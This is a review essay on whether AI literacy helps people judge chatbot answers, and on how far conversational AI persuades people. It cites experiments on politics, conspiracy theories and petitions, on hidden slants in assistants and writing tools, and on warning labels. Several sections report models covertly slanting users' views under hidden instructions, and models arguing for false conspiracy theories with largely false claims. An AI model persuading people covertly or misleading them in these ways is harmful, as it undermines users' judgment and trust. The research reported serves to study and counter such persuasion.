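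Nobody in these studies had to judge an AI answer, so the results don't show that people who know little about AI are gullible about its answers. Low scorers rated AI as less capable, and feared it more, than high scorers did. A student can be happy to hand in a poem written by AI without believing that AI is reliable.

The link between knowledge and use is also less certain for chatbots than for other tools. In Tully and colleagues' third study, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI product in the past six months, and the researchers averaged the five answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, analysed each kind separately. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was not statistically significant after adjusting for age, income and several other traits (p = 0.387). It was significant with the original study's adjustments (p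 = 0.010), so Inouzhe Valdes does not treat it as zero. For image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps, the link was strong with either set of adjustments. Each standard deviation of extra knowledge went with roughly one third lower odds of having used such a tool.

Careless answers may have produced some of that stronger link. For each of the four less familiar tools, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it. Anyone clicking at random would therefore have reported unusually heavy use, and also have failed the knowledge test. An attention check at the start screened out only four people.

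The reanalysis covers one of the seven studies. The undergraduates were also judging a text tool, and the link did appear in their stated intentions, though not in their past behavior.

### Technical knowledge and overconfidence

A different worry is that people who know about AI become too sure of themselves. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 US adults 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test (*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024, preprint of a paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*). Participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once on each problem. They solved 13.0 on average and thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.5.

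People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21). They thought they had solved more problems than the others, but they hadn't. A second study found almost the same correlation (0.20). In that study, how confident these people were in an answer was also a slightly worse guide to whether it was right than it was for others. The first study found a similar pattern, but it could have been due to chance.

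Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people with higher AI literacy assess themselves less accurately, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's errors. More importantly, participants rated their own knowledge instead of taking a test, and they did so after the problems. People who overrate their scores may also overrate their technical knowledge, a difficulty Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore describes people who think they understand AI, and provides very little evidence about how accurately people with real knowledge assess themselves.

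The study is also poor evidence that AI makes people overrate themselves. In the second study, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group without AI. The group with AI overestimated its score by 3.8 points, and the group without AI overestimated its score by 3.9.

### What happens when researchers teach people

Correlations can't show whether knowledge changes behaviour, because people who know about AI differ from others in many ways. In Tully and colleagues' third study, for example, people who scored high on the AI test also tended to score high on general knowledge. A trial that teaches some people about AI and not others avoids this problem.

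Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary of the trial, the text made students more likely to ignore correct suggestions.

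The students who read the text benefited less from good advice and were not measurably better protected from bad advice. This pattern is to be expected if a lesson gives people a general reason to doubt advice but no way to tell which advice to doubt. The students might have done better by working through the puzzles themselves, but reading about language models doesn't make people more willing to do that.

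Learning the mechanism more thoroughly may not change this. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy about 0.6 SD higher than a control group of 133 did. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's trust fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54. Both groups' materials discussed the limitations of AI, and the researchers think this may explain why trust fell in both. If so, hearing about the limitations mattered, and acting out the training added little. Lower trust is in any case not the same as better judgment. (A later section covers whether lessons and warnings of this kind protect people from persuasion.)

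A French school study had more success. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. The pupils then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, putting it to a model, judging the reply and trying again if necessary.

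Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended did six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed, so its answers tended to be generic or incomplete. Nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
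| Used it when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group also distinguished more sharply between the chatbot's answers to complete and incomplete questions when judging which answers were correct. Unlike Puppart and Aru's students, who became more dismissive, these pupils seem to have become more selective. They were not clearly better at spotting the incomplete questions themselves, with a d′ of 0.53 against 0.28 without the workshop, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger change was that they more often asked another question after a poor one.

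The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because whole classes attended the workshop or not depending on the timetable, and nobody measured how good the pupils were at science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The study also can't separate the effect of explaining how models work from the effect of the practice. The practice seems the more likely cause, because pupils could use it directly by comparing the suggested question with the full exercise they had on paper. Knowing that a model predicts words would not have told them that a detail was missing.

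The pupils also rated their familiarity with ChatGPT and their views of it. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with their scores, which is another reason to be wary of studies that rely on self-rated AI literacy.

### Knowing where models fail

Suppose an assistant gives a hundred answers, ten of which are wrong, and eight of those errors are among its twenty answers about obscure people. Two users each have time to check twenty answers. One knows that language models make things up, and even that they do so 10% of the time, but can only pick answers to check at random, and so will find two errors on average. The other has never heard of word prediction but knows that assistants are unreliable about obscure people, so this user checks those twenty answers and finds eight errors.

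The numbers are invented, but experiments suggest the same thing. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, descriptions of a system's typical failures looked more useful than general warnings. Seeing a failure may also help. *O impacto do ChatGPT na confiança no aconselhamento da IA*, a Portuguese thesis, reports that people who saw ChatGPT make a mistake trusted it less and got better at verifying what it told them later. They still found it easier to tell when another person was wrong than when ChatGPT was.

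Knowledge of a model's typical failures goes out of date, however. A lesson on the failures of GPT-4o would describe a model that few people now use. Models also often fail on just one of several nearly identical questions, and users couldn't predict which one from a description of typical failures. Habits like giving the assistant all the relevant details should stay useful for longer. In medical questions, for example, leaving out a symptom will probably remain a problem with any model that doesn't prompt the user for it.

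### Knowing the subject

People who know a subject can catch an individual error without knowing anything about AI. Several of CNTI's interviewees followed a topic closely enough to notice that a chatbot's information about it was out of date. One had asked about upcoming college football games and received the previous year's schedule.

Experiments also found that people who knew the subject were harder to mislead. In Møller and colleagues' video study, false answers did much less harm to people who had watched the relevant part. Gor and colleagues' trivia players almost never gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. Both groups differed from ordinary users in other ways, but the effects are much larger than those of the lessons about AI. On this evidence, knowing the subject helps most, knowing where models fail comes next, and knowing how they work does little by itself. Nobody has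 yet taught the three separately in one trial, so this ranking rests on comparisons between quite different experiments.

Only actual knowledge can help people judge an AI's answers. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, people who merely rated themselves as knowledgeable were no better at it. Real experts can also distrust AI too much, like the experienced tutors who rejected correct suggestions more often than laypeople did.

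Lay users lack expertise in the subject, which is often why they ask. But a little knowledge can expose some errors. For example, anyone who knows the rough populations of Brazil and South America can reject Theta's claim about them. One of CNTI's American interviewees relied fully on chatbots only for things that didn't matter much, and otherwise stuck to topics they knew enough about to judge the response.

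People's beliefs about a subject may also be wrong. Many of CNTI's interviewees checked an answer only when it felt wrong, and one in India judged ChatGPT's answers about gold prices by whether they "match [their] thinking". Users can catch errors this way when their beliefs are true, but when their beliefs are false, they will miss errors that agree with them and check correct answers that don't.

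## How far can a conversation with an AI move people's views?

People's own beliefs are a poor check on an AI's answers if the AI can change those beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, and even people with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their minds somewhat.

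Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier counterarguments to conspiracy theories had failed because they were too weak or too general. Influential theories had held that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they serve psychological needs. Unlike a leaflet, a model can respond to the particular detail that convinces someone. But a political party, an advertiser or anyone who wants to spread a falsehood could use the same method.

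### What makes a model persuasive

The largest set of experiments so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Its 76,977 UK participants rated their agreement with a political statement on one of 707 issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the versions of the AI, they moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

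The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
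| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

For the third row, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. Filtering replies this way made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's permission. The filter added much less to the leading companies' models, about 0.6 points on average.

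The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Some techniques from the study of persuasion, such as appealing to the user's moral values, worked worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Across the eight instructions tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This doesn't prove the claims persuaded people, since the instructions also changed other things about the conversation. The correlation of 0.76 is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99.

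When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. In fact-checking, 81% of all claims were rated accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The data support him, because false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to invent facts, which did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

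Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

### Moving voters

Many people have never thought much about the policies in these experiments, but most voters have an opinion of the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards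 him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. The US effects were probably smaller because American voters had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but they still changed their minds. The models were told to stay truthful, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to, and one side could spread more of them than the other.

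### AI against skilled human persuaders

A 10-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a good human persuader could move people in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and several groups of people tried to persuade members of the UK public on ten policy issues, in typed conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. One group was made up of debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

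| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement could have been due to chance.

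The AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from the amount of material it delivers than from any special skill at arguing. The restriction also made the conversations less enjoyable, which may partly explain why the lead disappeared. Because the debaters had to type, the results don't show who would be more persuasive face to face.

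Five to ten months later, the researchers again asked 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade for their opinions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a single conversation can still have a small effect months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to actions

People may tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without acting differently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore measured donations, comparing the AI with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had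 a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

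Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to shift opinions in favour of a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies was the most effective for getting signatures (23.7 points). Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The AI was therefore often getting sympathisers to act, which a campaign may value more than slightly changing its opponents' opinions.

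The researchers also found no correlation between how much each version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it gained. This is weaker evidence, because they compared only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, and the eight differed little in their effect on signing. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and nobody has shown that a seven-minute conversation could change a more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated.

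### Does the truth have an advantage?

If people recognise good arguments, an AI should persuade them of true claims more easily than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. They fact-checked the theories in the first three experiments and classed 91% as false, so an AI arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

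| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Neither side had a consistent advantage, except in the third row. The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it supported the theory, perhaps because they hadn't heard those arguments before.

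Arguments against the theories produced very large changes more often than arguments for them. With the first model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while only 7% moved that far towards it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage. But the average participant started at 55 out of 100 and so had more room to fall than to rise, which may explain part of the difference.

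The choice of participants also matters. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, true answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. Costello and colleagues chose theories that people were unsure about, so their participants had few grounds for resisting. Falsehoods might be less persuasive to people who have good reasons for their beliefs.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against them roughly unchanged. The first effect fell partly because in about 15% of conversations the model no longer argued for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, although fact-checking rated only about 6% of its claims as clearly false. A model can use true facts to support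 a false conclusion, for example by accurately describing several past secret government programmes and letting the reader infer that the one under discussion must also exist.

Developers can prevent much of this. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three companies' models mostly complied. Between 41% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 89% (Gemini 3 Pro) of their claims in favour of the theories were false. Gemini 3 Pro was also the least persuasive of the three, which is further evidence that false claims add little to persuasion. All four models are older than the ones people use now.

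The damage was reversible. Participants who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them and had a second conversation in which it refuted its false claims. With the first model, their belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, though, people misled by an AI don't usually get such a correction.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. They wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory lowered the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model. People may hesitate to publicly support a theory they only half believe.

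### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure the persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when an AI has to wait for the topic to come up. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and the other features of a commercial product, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. The 3,160 people in the experiment were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in those states as a whole.

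Participants first used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. One group of 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The assistant was to do this in one or two sentences whenever a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, but at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these groups, with 632 people, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of the policy.

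Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few politicians talk about it, it has supporters in both parties, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same effect on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
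| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. The hidden effect is small and may not exist, since its 95% confidence interval just touches zero. It was statistically significant because the researchers had decided in advance to test only for movement in the direction the AI argued. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

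For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The open conversation about basic income was therefore not unusually persuasive.

### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

One bottleneck was that the assistant had few openings to discuss basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the group. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still hadn't encountered it by the end. Other political subjects would have given the assistant fewer chances, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of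 conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

The other bottleneck was that a passing remark persuaded people very little. Some mentions of basic income were too hedged to count as arguing for the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation that did count by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on the people it reached, the researchers divided the effect on the whole group by this share:

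effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The calculation assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through those conversations. By this estimate, the lack of openings halved the effect. But even among people who got the message, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, so the weakness of passing remarks mattered more than their rarity. Hidden conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

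However, the timing of the measurements exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had last seen a remark about basic income days or weeks before the final survey. The hidden instruction had a larger effect, 0.099 SD, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, though these people may have differed from the others in other ways. If the open conversation's effect had faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month. That would be twice the effect on people reached by the remarks, rather than five times. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that would have measured the remaining effect, but they cancelled it because the hidden instruction's effect in the first survey was so small.

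The two models the assistant used, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, could persuade people. In a separate test before the launch, a single open conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Could small effects still matter?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. People seldom discuss politics with an assistant, and those who do are likely to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. Only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics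 more often or argue more forcefully, and users would be more likely to notice. The next section covers what users noticed in this experiment.

But 0.51% of every hundred million conversations is still about half a million. People may also ask assistants about politics more before an election than these figures suggest, since 13% of the eligible UK voters surveyed by Luettgau and colleagues had done so in 2024. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If the one-point shift in the yes-or-no vote were real, it would amount to 10,000 votes for every million users. However, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the experiment can't establish that any votes would change.

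The effect neither grew over eight weeks nor increased with the number of persuasive conversations, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that small effects add up with longer use. However, most people had so few of these conversations that the experiment barely tested heavy exposure. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand, and knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

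A company could also train a model to persuade, whereas Velez and colleagues only gave theirs a restrained instruction. Training like that tested by Hackenburg and colleagues might make each remark more effective, but it wouldn't make users bring up the subject. The experiment didn't test feeding the assistant biased sources either. On the other hand, basic income was an unusually easy subject on which to change people's views, and Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a major election.

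A hidden slant is more worrying when users raise the subject themselves, because the assistant doesn't have to introduce it. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this before their main experiment. They secretly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Those who got the slanted version were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media afterwards than those who got the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable by nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

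## Can people notice AI persuasion and resist it?

People can notice that an AI assistant is trying to persuade them, give its claims less weight, argue back or stop using it. One of these responses doesn't necessarily lead to another. People can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still find it convincing, and they also argue with assistants they don't suspect of trying to persuade them.

### How much do users notice?

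Velez and colleagues gave an AI assistant a hidden instruction to argue about basic income, and users noticed only faintly. In the final survey, these users rated their assistant 0.13 SD higher for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 SD higher for feeling biased, than people with an ordinary assistant did. Each difference is about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, roughly the same as if one user in thirty had moved from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The instruction was far more restrained than a blatant case that Velez and colleagues mention, in which the chatbot Grok began bringing claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025.

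Forty percent of these users never came across the subject, so they had nothing to notice. If only the others grew suspicious, their ratings rose by about 0.2 SD. People who had the single open conversation about basic income noticed far more. They rated that chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade, and 1.28 SD higher for bias, than a comparison group rated a chat about autumn. Yet the open conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as the hidden remarks did, so noticing the attempt did not make people immune to it.

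A slant in an AI writing assistant's suggestions is easy to miss. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text and had a hidden instruction to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people about as far the other way.

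Jakesch and colleagues then asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable." Only 10% of people disagreed when the assistant had supported their view, compared with 30% when it had contradicted their view. People seem better at noticing a slant against their view than one in its favour. The question may undercount those who noticed, because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and the researchers asked about people's original views only after the task. But few people thought the assistant had influenced them either. Among those it had contradicted, about 20% thought it had affected their argument.

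Several of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, one with GPT-3.5 and 1,485 people and the other with GPT-4 and 1,097. The essays covered standardised testing, the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions in the first experiment moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the assistant's words. People who only read the same arguments as a list moved less. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

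### Does noticing protect people?

In the best-known test, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 US Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, and to get advice on dividing a city's leftover budget among four services. Participants from both parties moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. Democrats with the conservative chatbot, for example, cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

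Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. The other possible answers were "likely no" and "definitely no", so random answers would have been right about half the time. Judging whether users could detect the slant also requires knowing what share of people called the neutral chatbot biased.

People who recognised the chatbot's bias changed their views about as much as those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't help people resist it. The groups were small, perhaps too small to show a difference, as Fisher and colleagues caution. People the chatbot had persuaded may also have become less inclined to call it biased.

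The slant was hard to detect or resist, perhaps because it lay in what the chatbots emphasized. All three used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative one stressed citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed investing in education for a fairer society. A user could have checked each sentence, found nothing false, and still come away with a one-sided picture of the budget.

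Fisher and colleagues' data offer little support for their suggestion that educating people about AI might protect them better than changing the models. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected in one comparison, among Democrats discussing conservative topics, and two results in the budget task were borderline. With so many comparisons, one or two such results could easily occur by chance. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and in other experiments such self-ratings have been a poor guide to actual judgment.

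### Telling people about the source

If users rarely notice a slant on their own, someone else could point it out. Researchers have tried several messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told readers that an AI had written an argument. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that language models may be trying to persuade them.

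| What people learned beforehand | Tested by | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI model wrote this text | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| AI may be biased, though its designers aim for balance | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% less |
| The same, plus its chief executive's ties to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less |
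| Language models can have instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% less |

The studies used different topics and scales, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

Lawmakers have favoured labelling AI-generated content, and the EU's AI Act, for example, requires it for some content. Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, so readers hadn't overlooked the labels.

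A label saying that AI wrote a message identifies the author but gives the reader no reason to think the author is wrong or has an agenda. Calling the AI an "expert" may even have made its message more persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results from earlier studies. In one, people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, while in another they rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

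DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 US participants talk with GPT-4.1 about a view they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants also received a message warning of political bias in the AI. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who received no message, and by 0.86 among those who received the strongest one. Of the participants who had firmly held the misconception, 34.4% gave it up completely without a message, compared with 22.1% with the strongest message.

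The strongest message used only true facts and real photographs. Republicans saw a photograph of Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, with Nancy Pelosi and read about the donations to Democrats. Democrats saw one of Altman with Donald Trump and read about a million-dollar gift to Trump's inaugural fund. The message could present the same chatbot as an opponent of either party, and both Republicans and Democrats became more resistant to it. A politician who wants supporters to ignore an AI's corrections could use the same method.

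DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general note advising people to treat AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth." It reduced persuasion by less than 0.03 points on the same scale, which could easily be due to chance. The note resembles the disclaimers that AI companies already use.

### A warning about motives

Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general and only a few sentences long. They told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have goals other than accuracy. They added that somebody may have prompted a model to persuade or manipulate, in which case it may emphasise one side of an issue.

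In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged five measures of people's views, including which of two charities they thought should receive $100. In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some of them learned which side the model would take.

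| Warning | Reduction in attitude change (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, general | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Study 2, general | 3.2 | Just below 0 to 6.5 |
| Study 2, general plus the AI's side | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |
| Both studies combined | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.4 |

Telling people which side the AI was on added no measurable benefit, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a modest one. People can probably work out an assistant's side from its first message.

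Orchinik and Rand's main result is that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with a confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. (The 46% in the earlier table leaves out the version that named a side.) On average, the warnings prevented 2.1 points of attitude change out of 100, which is only a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved without a warning. The percentage reduction is larger than a quarter because the researchers averaged the percentages and the points separately, over 32 comparisons in which unwarned people had moved by very different amounts. A one-point reduction counts as 50% where people would otherwise have moved two points, but as 5% where they would have moved twenty.

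Some of the 8.4-point movement was probably regression to the mean, because the AI nearly always argued against a person's starting view and nobody had a neutral conversation for comparison. If so, the warnings removed an even larger share of the real persuasion. But the warnings may also look more effective than they were, because people who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might not want to admit that it changed their minds.

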